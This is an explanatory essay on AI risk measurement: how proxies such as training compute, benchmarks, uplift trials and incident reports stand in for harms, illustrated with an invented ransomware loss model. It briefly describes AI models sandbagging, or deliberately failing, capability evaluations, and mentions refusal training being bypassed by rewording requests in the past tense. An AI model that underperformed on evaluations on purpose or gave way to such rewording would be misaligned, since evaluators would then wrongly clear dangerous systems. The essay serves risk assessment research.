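# Choosing measurable proxies for AI risks, and how predictive skill is lost along a chain of indicators

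## What cannot be observed directly, and what stands in for it

Risk management for artificial intelligence (AI) means identifying how an AI system could cause harm, estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be, and reducing it to an acceptable level. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems do this work, as do regulators and independent researchers. For most of the serious risks, they cannot directly measure what they want to know, such as the probability that a language model will help somebody build a weapon next year. They instead measure something related, such as the amount of computation used to train the model or its score on an exam, and use that to estimate the risk.

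A *target* is a quantity that one wants to know but cannot measure directly. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in its place. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure to judge a patient's chance of a stroke, and they have decades of records of patients who did or did not have strokes. Nobody has such records for the worst things AI might do, so choosing a proxy for them requires much more argument than it does in medicine.

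### Three kinds of target

Some targets are incidents that have already happened but have not been fully counted. For example, nobody knows exactly how many firms lost money last year to fraud that an AI system helped to carry out, although an exact number exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that public collections of such cases, including the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), depend on voluntary reports. Even people willing to report may not know what to report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A clerk who clicks on a fraudulent email, for instance, seldom learns whether a person or a model wrote it.

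Other targets are capabilities, meaning what a system is able to do. The difficulty of measuring these is less obvious, because anyone with access to the system can test it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *criterion*, which can be measured directly, from a *construct*, an abstract quality that can be measured only through proxies. In the paper's example, a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is fair evidence that it can also do the linear algebra exercises in a textbook, since the two kinds of problem share techniques. It is poor evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, which includes much that olympiad problems don't require. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Most of the capabilities that worry people in AI safety, such as running a cyberattack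 without human help, are very different from what can be measured directly.

Testing whether a model can help with weapons development may require asking it to do some of that work, and a realistic trial can itself create a security risk. Models can also perform worse under test than elsewhere, a pattern known as *sandbagging*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have observed this in experiments. Testers also often give a model fewer attempts and weaker tools than its eventual users will. Both problems make scores too low. Multiple-choice tests let a model find the right answer by a shortcut, which makes scores too high. Because errors run in both directions, adding a safety margin to the score is not enough to correct it.

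The last kind of target is the risk of future harm, which is hard to observe. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. It gives the example of a company that, by releasing a system, might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon. To observe an increase of one in ten thousand, one would have to release the system in tens of thousands of otherwise identical worlds and count how often a malicious actor obtained such a weapon.

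Some risks can be estimated even though the harm is very rare. American aviation rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite, set the acceptable probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers check this by working up from the failure rates of parts they have tested and understand, rather than by flying a billion hours. Computer scientists cannot yet do the equivalent for AI, since they have no robust way to quantify how reliably a system will avoid a given harmful behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues note that for some risks, such as people losing control of an AI system, there are no relevant historical data.

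Incidents, capabilities and risk are different targets that are easy to confuse. A year without incidents is compatible with a large risk if the dangerous event is rare or takes a long time to prepare. A dangerous capability does little damage in a system that nobody can access, so the risk from a model still has to be worked out after a company reports what the model can do.

### A chain from computing power to harm

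An example will make the rest easier to follow. Suppose that a regulator worries about ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a case in which criminal groups of moderate means use AI to collect the email addresses of small and medium-sized firms, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. The regulator wants to know how much additional money firms will lose because a new model exists. Between the first thing anyone can measure about that model and the loss stand several other quantities:

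training compute → benchmark score → real-task ability → uplift to a user → attempts at misuse → harm

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Its developer knows roughly what the figure will be before training starts. Models trained with more compute have tended to score higher on *benchmarks*, which are standardised tests that give every model the same fixed set of tasks. The tasks should resemble real use, but often they do so only loosely.

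*Real-task ability* is what a model can do outside the test, such as writing code that works on a company's actual network, where the objective may be vague and nobody has prepared the problem. Benchmark scores can mislead people about this ability. The International AI Safety Report describes a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of their more reliable counterparts. Some evidence about behaviour beyond benchmarks comes from *red-teaming*, in which people or automated systems try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. A successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, but not how often real users will find it.

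*Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a task compared with the tools the person already has. A model may therefore be very good at writing malicious code and still give little uplift to a criminal who can already buy equally good code. In an *uplift trial*, researchers give the same task to one group with the AI system and to another with only the existing tools, and compare the results. Uplift causes damage only if someone attempts an attack, and even then not if the victim keeps good backups.

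Each arrow in the example is a *link*, the statistical or causal relation between two neighbouring quantities, and the whole series is a *chain*. Most quantities in a chain are both a target and a proxy. Real-task ability, for example, is what a benchmark writer tries to measure, but someone worried about ransomware uses it as a proxy for that risk.

A proxy becomes an *indicator* when someone adopts it for regular tracking or to trigger action. Training compute became an indicator in the European Union when the AI Act classed general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, which places stricter duties on their developers. Companies mostly prefer indicators further along the chain. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries, notes that limits on risk often take the form of measurable indicators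 such as model test results.

Choosing a proxy means trading closeness to the harm against the chance of measuring anything in time. Proxies near the harm are expensive and come late. An uplift trial, only two links from the harm, needs a finished model and many qualified participants. Compute is at the early end of the chain, five links from the harm, but it is easy to count and available in advance. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, though they call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk". They rate capabilities as a better proxy, and consider direct estimates of risk ideal in theory but still highly unreliable in practice.

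### How much a proxy predicts

Making that trade sensibly requires a way to measure how good a proxy is. Weather forecasters have long had to answer for their predictions, and they have the clearest vocabulary for this. *Forecast verification*, a reference site maintained by meteorologists, distinguishes accuracy, or how closely forecasts match what happened, from *skill*, or accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will be accurate almost every day, but it is useless because everyone already expects clear skies. Forecasts about AI catastrophes can also be accurate without being informative. If an event occurs in one year out of a hundred, a person who predicts every January that it will not occur that year is right 99% of the time without knowing anything about AI.

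*Predictive skill* removes this free credit by comparing the forecast with a baseline, usually the long-run average:

predictive skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast only as good as the baseline, here the average, has a skill of 0. Skill has no lower limit, since a forecast can be worse than the baseline by any amount. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a lesson for meteorologists, concludes that one might as well use the baseline when the forecast is worse. In the lesson's example, the baseline is wrong by 2 degrees on average and the forecast has a skill of 25%, so the forecast is half a degree better but still misses by 1.5 degrees.

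People who study proxies more often report a *correlation*, written *r*. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line on a chart that plots each AI model's benchmark score against its success at real tasks. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they show no linear trend. Correlation ignores constant error, so a forecast that is always ten degrees too warm can still have a correlation of 1 with the temperature.

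Correlation and skill are related, and the relation is less flattering than most readers of a correlation suppose. Take squared errors, so that large misses count heavily, and a forecast that is right on average. The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* breaks skill into parts, and for a long series of such forecasts the breakdown comes to

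skill = 2*ar* − *a*² = *r*² − (*a* − *r*)²

where *a* is the spread of the forecasts divided by the spread of the outcomes. The second form shows at once what the best forecaster does. The subtracted term vanishes when *a* equals *r*, that is, when the forecaster pulls every prediction towards the average in proportion to the weakness of the correlation. The skill is then *r*², and no other forecast that is a straight-line function of the proxy can do better.

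With a correlation of 0.7, which many people would call strong, the skill is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so slightly more than half of the squared error remains. A forecaster who lets the predictions vary as widely as the outcomes do (*a* = 1), instead of shrinking them toward the average, gets a skill of only 40%. With any correlation below 0.5, this forecaster would do worse than someone who had never seen the proxy.

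Squared error is hard to interpret, so suppose that models' success rates on real tasks typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points. Someone who predicts the average for every model will typically be off by 20 points, while someone who uses a benchmark that has a correlation of 0.7 with real-task success will typically be off by about 14. This 29% reduction in the typical error is useful, but a model could still be much more capable than its score suggests.

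Because the correlation is squared, skill also falls faster than correlation. *Common Verification Methods*, another guide from meteorology, shows forecasts of wind at sea whose correlation with the observed wind falls from 0.789 at the start to 0.595 for forecasts 36 hours ahead. That is a drop of about a quarter, while the skill of the best straight-line forecast drops by more than two fifths, from 62% to 35%. In a chain, the correlations of successive links may multiply under certain conditions, which reduces skill further.

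These calculations need pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and weather services have thousands of them. The World Meteorological Organization's standard sets a minimum of 90 pairs even for a table that sorts forecasts and outcomes into three categories each. For the early links of the ransomware chain, researchers can collect and test a reasonable number of models. No pairs exist for the link between attempts and a catastrophe that has never occurred, so any correlation someone assigns to that link is a judgement.

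### Predicting the target and judging a safeguard

A proxy can be used to predict a target or to judge whether a safeguard has lowered it, and a proxy that is good for one use may be useless for the other. Prediction requires only that the proxy vary with the target. A barometer predicts storms because low air pressure both brings on bad weather and moves the needle, but holding the needle in place would not prevent a storm. Judging a safeguard requires a proxy that falls when the safeguard lowers the target and stays the same when it does not.

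AI developers often use one measurement both to detect a hazard and to check whether they have removed it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' published safety policies, quotes a provider on WMDP (short for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy"), a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The provider describes it as a "proxy evaluation for hazardous knowledge" and also as a benchmark for *unlearning*, which is further training meant to suppress such knowledge in a model. A high score is a reasonable cause for concern. But if the score falls after unlearning, the developer can't tell from the score whether the knowledge is gone or the model has merely stopped producing it in reply to this sort of question. The second explanation is plausible, since the International AI Safety Report warns that present unlearning methods can lack robustness.

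Refusal rates raise the same problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and can count how often a model refuses a list of them. Researchers have bypassed this training by rewording requests in the past tense. A model can therefore refuse everything on the list and remain nearly as useful as before to an attacker who rephrases. To learn whether the safeguard reduces uplift, researchers would have to run the uplift trial with and without it, and let participants try to bypass it.

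A proxy can also fail by staying the same while the risk falls. If a company finds and closes the accounts of ransomware gangs, attempts at misuse may drop, but the model's benchmark score will not change, because the safeguard acts later in the chain than the benchmark. Training compute is the extreme case. It helps somewhat in predicting which models will be dangerous, but it is no help in judging a safeguard, because nothing a developer does to a finished model can reduce the compute already used to train it.

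## Tracing the steps from a measurable quantity to the harm

A chain such as the one from training compute to ransomware losses is a set of causal claims, and it helps to write those claims down before choosing anything to measure. An analyst who starts from an available test score will tend to build a story around that score. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe this habit in current practice in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. People often write scenarios and produce estimates as separate projects, so they quantify whatever they happen to have data for.

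*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts with a hazard, an event and a consequence, and then draws the steps between them. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For ransomware, the hazard might be a model that can write malicious code, the event a gang locking a firm's files, and the consequence the money the firm loses.

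The analyst also has to specify who would use the model. A model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it can't supply centrifuges, so the explanation is far more useful to a state with a nuclear industry than to a hobbyist. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, therefore recommends stating what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model eases and which constraints remain.

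### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers have two standard ways to draw such a chain. Both were first used on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear plant.

An *event tree* starts from one event and branches forward, with a probability on each branch. In an invented example, a gang attacks 100 firms and gets into 28. Security staff stop the gang at 21 of those, and at the other 7 it steals and locks the files.

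A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backward to whatever had to happen first. Its branches meet at logical gates. At an AND gate every condition is necessary, so the probabilities multiply, provided that each one already assumes the others before it. At an OR gate any one route is enough. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

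If the gang has a 10% chance of getting in through a software flaw and a 20% chance of getting in by tricking an employee, both routes fail 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time, so the gang gets in 28% of the time. Sometimes an attacker can try only one route, because a failed attempt would alert the victim. In that case, if half the gangs choose each route, 15% of them get in.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends working both forward from a model's capabilities and backward from a harm. Working forward may reveal harms that nobody had listed. Working backward is more useful for choosing proxies, because it reveals necessary conditions that no test of the model would suggest, such as a criminal's willingness to attack.

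Tree models suit reactor accidents better than crimes, because a gang that meets a good defence may change its method, which a broken valve cannot do. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models show one likely attack against one assumed defence, and so need frequent replacement.

### From 560 combinations to a baseline

SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed the most detailed procedure of this kind for AI. Its paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps. The first three build the chain and quantify it for a world without AI. The last three depend on the first three and use benchmark scores and expert judgement to estimate what AI adds.

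The first step is to choose scenarios by actor, target and type of attack. For cybercrime, the actors fall into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. The targets come from American and British lists of critical sectors, and the types of attack from records of real incidents. Together these give 560 combinations, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) cut to nine in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and dropped duplicates, unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists attacking power plants, and attacks in which they expected AI to make little difference. In one of the nine, a mid-level criminal group breaks into a small firm through a flaw in its public-facing software, then steals and locks its data. They included another in which the same group attacks a large firm, to explore whether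 AI brings better-defended victims within reach.

The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so the nine scenarios can't be used to estimate how often AI helps in cybercrime generally. A preference for familiar attacks also excludes attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that many such models give lower bounds on risk. Defenders can still use a lower bound to compare two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

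The second step is to break each scenario into four quantities:

expected annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The first two are separate because AI might affect them differently. It could draw new people into crime, or let existing criminals work faster.

The probability of success has to be broken down the most. Murray and colleagues took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. For each relevant tactic, an expert estimates the chance that an attacker who has completed the previous one will succeed. Murray and colleagues also considered drawing a detailed tree for a typical victim's network, but decided against it because no single network represents all the others, data at that level are sparse, and experts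 would have had to supply too many numbers.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps can give the wrong answer if each rate isn't conditional on success at the earlier steps. Suppose that half of all gangs are skilled, and that skilled gangs always get into the network and take control of it, while unskilled gangs can do neither. Each step then has a success rate of 50% across all gangs, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But every gang that gets in also takes control, so the right answer is 50%.

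The third step is to estimate the *baseline*, here the level of risk when attackers have no useful AI, not the simple forecast used as a reference for measuring skill. Subtracting it from the risk with AI gives the *marginal risk*, the part that AI adds. Murray and colleagues drew on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and had a specialist review each scenario. Many of their statistics covered the preceding two or three years, before criminals had widely adopted AI.

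Measuring how much AI helps attackers will be harder for later researchers. Jackson and colleagues expect that as attackers build AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see, nobody will have clean records of attacks without it. Older records avoid that problem but describe attacks on older defences. Researchers could instead run an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without AI, but this is much more expensive than reading incident reports.

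### How finely to divide the chain

The number of steps is up to the analyst. Murray and colleagues quote a much coarser version from Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

An assessor can apply the formula to dozens of risks in the time it takes to model one cyberattack in detail. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to a narrower one. The formula is less helpful for choosing a proxy, because once a test has shown that the capability exists, the first factor is 1 and all the remaining uncertainty is in two large factors that the test does not measure.

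Smaller steps are easier to match with a test, since most benchmarks cover narrow skills. They also show where an attack is most likely to fail, and so where a defence or a better measurement would help most. An expert may find it easier to judge whether a gang can write a certain kind of malicious code than whether its whole attack will work.

Splitting a step can make the estimate worse. An expert who estimates how often gangs get into small firms can draw on known cases, including those where nobody found out how the gang got in. If the analyst replaces this question with one about software flaws and another about tricked employees, the calculation leaves out gangs that bought a stolen password. Experts may also imagine different attacks. If one estimates the chance of entry for a quiet intruder and another estimates the chance of theft for a fast and noisy one, the product of their estimates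 doesn't describe a realistic attack.

Adding steps also adds relations between them. Jackson and colleagues note that five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. These quantities may be related, since a model good at one part of an attack is probably good at others, but most current risk models assume they are independent. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justify more complicated models, which can look precise while depending heavily on guesses.

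Murray and colleagues keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the steps cover the different ways AI could help. They avoid a further split in any of these cases:

- The result of the new step would send the attacker down a different path.
- The attack could succeed without the new step.
- An earlier step already counts the same failure.
- Choosing which sub-steps to include would add more error than asking for one overall estimate, as often happens when data exist on the result but not on how attackers achieved it.

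I think the last rule is the most important for proxies, because it will often conflict with the wish for a step that matches a benchmark.

### Testing a reviewer with false numbers

Because many of the baseline figures rest on judgement, Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad ones. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario, rewrote the supporting reasons to match, and gave the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. They raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50% to 85% and the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and cut the chance of collecting valuable files from 90% to 25%.

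He objected to all three. He called the first "probably a little high", suggesting about 60%, and said the second also felt a little high. He disagreed more firmly with the third because he didn't expect that step to be a significant obstacle. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cybercrime.

That is too strong a conclusion from one reviewer and three numbers. A person who notices only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight. This reviewer also knew that the scenario might contain false values, which would make anyone more suspicious. The paper gives his comments on the three altered figures but not his reaction to the other nine, so he may have objected to some of those too. Two of his three objections were mild, even though the two raised figures behind them would together have more than doubled the attack's estimated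 chance of success. Even if a reviewer always preferred the original numbers, that would show only that he agreed with the researchers, who warned that their sources for all three were weak.

Commenting on the third figure, he said that a gang that gets about 60% of the files it wanted often has enough for extortion. The model treats each step as either a success or a failure and requires every step to succeed, so it can count a profitable attack as a failed one.

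### An extortion case with invented numbers

The table below applies the four quantities to gangs that steal and lock small firms' files. **All the numbers in it are invented.** The last column shows whether anyone could measure a proxy for the change that AI makes.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Measurable proxy for AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active gangs | 200 | 240 | None |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 75 | Partial: time saved in an uplift trial |
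| Entry through a software flaw | 10% | 20% | Yes: tests on real software flaws |
| Entry by tricking an employee | 20% | 25% | Partial: a trial with volunteers |
| Stealing and locking files once inside | 25% | 30% | Yes: exercises on a simulated network |
| Damage per successful attack | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |

Without AI, the gangs make 200 × 50 = 10,000 attempts a year. They get in 28% of the time by one route or the other, and a quarter of those intrusions succeed, so 7% of attempts succeed. That makes 700 successful attacks and a loss of $70 million. With AI, they make 18,000 attempts. They get in 40% of the time and succeed in 12% of attempts, which makes 2,160 successful attacks and a loss of $216 million. The marginal risk from AI is therefore $146 million a year.

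A "yes" in the table means only that a relevant test is possible, and its score may not predict what happens in a real attack. The partial proxies are weaker still. A trial can show that AI halves the time an attack takes, but not whether a gang would use the saved time to attack more firms. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for tricking employees, so they relied on scores from hacking tasks.

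For the rows marked "none", records can help estimate the baseline. Police and security firms can estimate how many gangs were active last year, and victims can report what they lost. But no test of a new model will show how many people will take up extortion because of it, since that number also depends on their other ways to earn money and their fear of arrest.

Suppose a regulator updates only the two rows marked "yes" and leaves everything else at baseline. The estimated loss rises from $70 million to $108 million, which captures $38 million of the $146 million increase, or about a quarter. A better hacking benchmark would not account for the rest, because most of it comes from more gangs making more attempts.

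## Choosing candidate indicators

Police could count the new gangs in the extortion example, but only after those gangs had started operating. Besides timing and closeness to the harm, an analyst has to consider what each measurement costs and whether anyone can repeat it for the next model.

The table compares seven kinds of candidate indicator. A *bottleneck skill* is one that experts believe an attacker needs. Signs in the outside world are changes observable without testing a model, such as a change in the price of malicious code on criminal markets. Distances are measured in links of the ransomware chain, and the other entries are rough.

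| Candidate | Links from harm | Cost | Time to a result | Repeatable for each new model? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 | Almost none | Immediate | Yes | Longest: known before training |
| Benchmark | 4 | Low once written | Days | Yes | From late training onward |
| Test of a bottleneck skill | 3 | Moderate | Days to weeks | Usually | Shortly before release |
| Red-teaming | 3 | Moderate to high | Weeks | Only with new work | Shortly before release |
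| Uplift trial | 2 | Very high | Months | No | Often none for the model tested |
| Signs in the outside world | 1 or more | Varies | Varies | Not tied to one model | From years to none |
| Incident reports | 0 | Low to collect, high to investigate | Months or years | Not tied to one model | None for the first harm |

Developers can use several indicators in sequence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI companies, describes how developers use easily gathered evidence to decide which models need more demanding tests. Some developers exempt models below a certain amount of compute, unless the model is specialized in a dangerous area, for example because it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Next, they compare benchmark scores. If a new model scores consistently lower than an older one they have already judged safe,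 they may end the assessment there, usually within days.

Otherwise, developers test bottleneck skills, which takes a few days to a couple of weeks. For instance, if novices still can't carry out laboratory procedures with the model's help, developers may conclude that the model adds little to the risk of a biological attack. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate a large part of the attack, with and without the model.

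The usefulness of a bottleneck test depends on the choice of bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of inventing new biological threats, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that fails at this may still help an attacker in other ways. An attacker can also combine two models, each of which fails where the other succeeds. And a model that fails today may pass next year with better tools, even if nobody has changed the model.

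To run a simulation safely, researchers give the participants a laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone. The comparison between the two groups may still be fair, but it applies only to people who already have these things.

Developers can get some warning before any of these tests by measuring *perplexity*, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They can track it on scientific writing throughout training, even when a benchmark might not yet be informative. An unusual fall suggests that the model deserves closer attention, but nobody can yet reliably predict from it how well the model will do real work.

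### What better evidence costs

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ranks the types of evidence that AI makes biological attacks more likely. Theoretical arguments rank lowest. They persuaded many of the first people to work on the problem but seldom convince sceptics. *Evals*, which are tests of a model done entirely on computers, rank above them and range from multiple-choice exams to long tasks in a simulated research environment. Uplift studies in real laboratories rank higher still, and actual attacks or near misses rank highest.

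A demonstration, such as a striking conversation with a chatbot, may prove that a capability exists. SecureBio treats demonstrations as a way to present stronger evidence, not as a substitute for it, and they have no level of their own.

Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. An uplift study large enough to give a clear answer costs millions. Researchers might manage one a year, far too few to test every release. In SecureBio's view, only one study so far, a randomised trial by Active Site, has been large enough. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and readers may then mistake the result for evidence of safety.

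Benchmarks are much cheaper than trials, which is a strong reason to use them, but even a large set of benchmarks can miss what a funder needs to know. For the $3 million cost of one trial, a funder could develop 30 benchmarks at $100,000 each. If all 30 test what a model knows, and the attackers' main difficulty is hands-on work, the funder will still not know whether the model helps attackers.

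SecureBio proposes using a few trials to find out which benchmarks to trust. Vaccine researchers do something similar when they measure antibodies instead of waiting to see who falls ill. During a trial, researchers would record where a model failed to help people avoid a common laboratory mistake. They would then look for a benchmark task about the same method and check whether the models that gave better help in the laboratory also do better on the task. If they do, researchers could use the task to estimate uplift for later models without running a new trial for each one.

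This is a sensible plan, but it will take a long time to produce a reliable correlation. A trial that compares three models gives only three data points, and many useless benchmarks would rank three models correctly by luck. In the early years, the detailed records of what went wrong may be more useful than the correlation.

Even at the top of the hierarchy, the evidence can be ambiguous. SecureBio expects the first people to misuse AI in this way to be those who could almost have succeeded without it. Investigators would then have to show that the small amount of help from AI made the difference, and they could do so only after an attack.

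### Choosing among benchmarks

In the fourth step of their procedure, Murray and colleagues choose *key risk indicators* (KRIs), the measurements from which they estimate AI's effect on each part of an attack. They use benchmarks because these are cheap and quick to run. They consider red-teaming and uplift studies more comprehensive, but the results apply to only one model and soon go out of date. Incident reports are too scarce for statistics, and an incident involving an old model may provide little evidence about a new one.

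They require three things of a benchmark:

- The best models must score well below the maximum. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when leading models score so high that it no longer tells them apart.
- Researchers must accept it as a meaningful measure. The team judges this by citations and by whether influential leaderboards include it.
- Its tasks must resemble what the attacker does in the scenario, and specialists check this before anyone makes an estimate.

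These criteria can conflict. A benchmark needs time to collect citations, and by then models may have saturated it. Relevance can also conflict with acceptance, because a test that closely resembles a biological attack may be too dangerous to publish, and outsiders can't cite or check an unpublished test.

Murray and colleagues add three constraints to simplify their work, and note that later researchers could relax them. They exclude benchmarks on which another AI system grades the answers, because replacing the grader would make old scores incomparable with new ones. They avoid large collections of small questions, because an expert would have to combine many of them to estimate one step of an attack. They also want tasks they can rank by difficulty, so that they can assume a model that solves a hard task would solve the easier ones.

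The last constraint lets experts estimate, for each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, how likely an attacker would be to succeed with a model that can solve that task but nothing harder. Few benchmarks rank their tasks by difficulty, so the researchers have a language model score and sort the tasks in several ways, then combine the results. Specialists who ranked the tasks by hand largely agreed with the order.

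The constraints are reasonable for hacking, where a program can check whether the attacker has captured a file, but they exclude much of what matters in other areas. Deciding whether a message would deceive an employee takes judgement, so grading such messages automatically usually requires another model. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge fail the constraint on small questions. The ordering constraint rules out benchmarks that reveal uneven abilities, as when a model finds an obscure software flaw but then fails to install a program. An attacker can work around that weakness, so the model may be more dangerous than its rank suggests.

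### Present with the danger, absent without it

A benchmark can meet all of these criteria and still be a poor warning. Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, proposed two conditions for an accurate indicator. It should be present when the important event happens or nearly happens, and absent when the event does not. If *E* is the event and *Y* is the indicator, then

P(*Y* | *E*) ≈ 1 and P(not *Y* | not *E*) ≈ 1

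An indicator fails the condition on absence if developers can reach it when the event is not near, for example by training a model for one famous test. It also fails if it depends on something irrelevant, such as many researchers working on a problem because it has become a symbol of progress.

No real indicator meets both conditions perfectly, so it helps to combine them in one number. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more often an indicator fires when the danger is present than when it is absent:

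likelihood ratio = P(*Y* | *E*) ÷ P(*Y* | not *E*)

A forecaster updates a forecast by multiplying the odds by this ratio. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. With a ratio of 8, the odds become 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%. With a ratio of 1.3, they become 1.3 to 19, or about 6.4%.

The next table uses **invented numbers** to show where such ratios could come from. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 models are dangerous, and that there are two indicators. One fires when a model passes a difficult practical exercise, and the other fires when a model passes a knowledge quiz.

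| | Practical exercise | Knowledge quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass, of 100 | 80 | 91 |
| Harmless models that pass, of 1,900 | 190 | 1,330 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 8 | 1.3 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 30% | 6.4% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Predictive skill | 20% | 1% |

The quiz catches more of the dangerous models than the exercise does, but 70% of the harmless models also pass it, so a pass is very weak evidence of danger. When a danger is rare, reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching the last few dangerous models. If the exercise caught all 100 dangerous models, the chance of danger after a pass would rise only from 30% to 34%, whereas halving its false alarms would raise that chance to 46%.

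A failed quiz is much more informative than a passed one. A fail lowers the chance of danger to 1.6%, almost as low as after a failed exercise, but the quiz clears only 579 models, compared with 1,730 for the exercise. SecureBio also argues for using evals to rule out danger, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge, even when testers have tried hard to draw it out, probably can't help with the attack. That effort matters because a model could fail on purpose. If half of the 80 dangerous models that pass the exercise deliberately failed it instead, the chance of danger after a fail would nearly triple, to 3.4%. For a catastrophic risk, wrongly clearing a model does far more harm than a false alarm.

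The last row shows skill as defined earlier, with squared errors and the 5% average as the baseline. Even predictions based on the exercise reduce the error by only a fifth, because most models that pass it are harmless.

Nobody has a list of which real models are dangerous, so these likelihood ratios are judgements, as are the correlations for the last links of a chain.

### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

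If likelihood ratios have to come from judgement, someone should collect the judgements systematically. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, did this for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They define extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

A *conditional tree* is a diagram of events, each of which makes a final outcome more or less likely. In the researchers' made-up medical example, vaccination halves a person's chance of infection, and exposure to the disease then multiplies it by 3.5. For AI, they interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Each person gave a probability of extinction, named events that would change it substantially, and estimated the new probability if those events happened. The events had to be at least 10% likely, though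 for some this probability assumed that an earlier event in the tree had occurred.

The team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later, and asked eight superforecasters to estimate how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast. From these estimates they calculated the *value of information*, the amount by which a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast. A question scores low if the event would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if the event is likely but would barely change the forecast. Dafoe makes the related point that people learn more from watching whether an event occurs when its probability is near 50% than when they are almost sure it won't.

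Scores run from 0% to 100%, where 100% means the answer would settle the final question completely. The highest average score, 6.34%, went to a question about AI causing deaths on a large scale and the response failing. The highest-scoring of the popular questions that McCaslin and colleagues took from two forecasting websites scored 0.28%. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For later dates, the difference was larger in the sample but not statistically significant.

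The comparison somewhat favours the interviews, because people on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them, whether or not those questions bear on extinction. The method also takes a lot of work. Some of the forecasts were made in a minute or less, and eight people is a small sample. Most importantly, the scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. If they have misunderstood how AI leads to catastrophe, a question can score well and still be a bad indicator. Researchers can start checking in 2030 whether the forecasters change their minds as they predicted, but that won't show whether those changes are justified.

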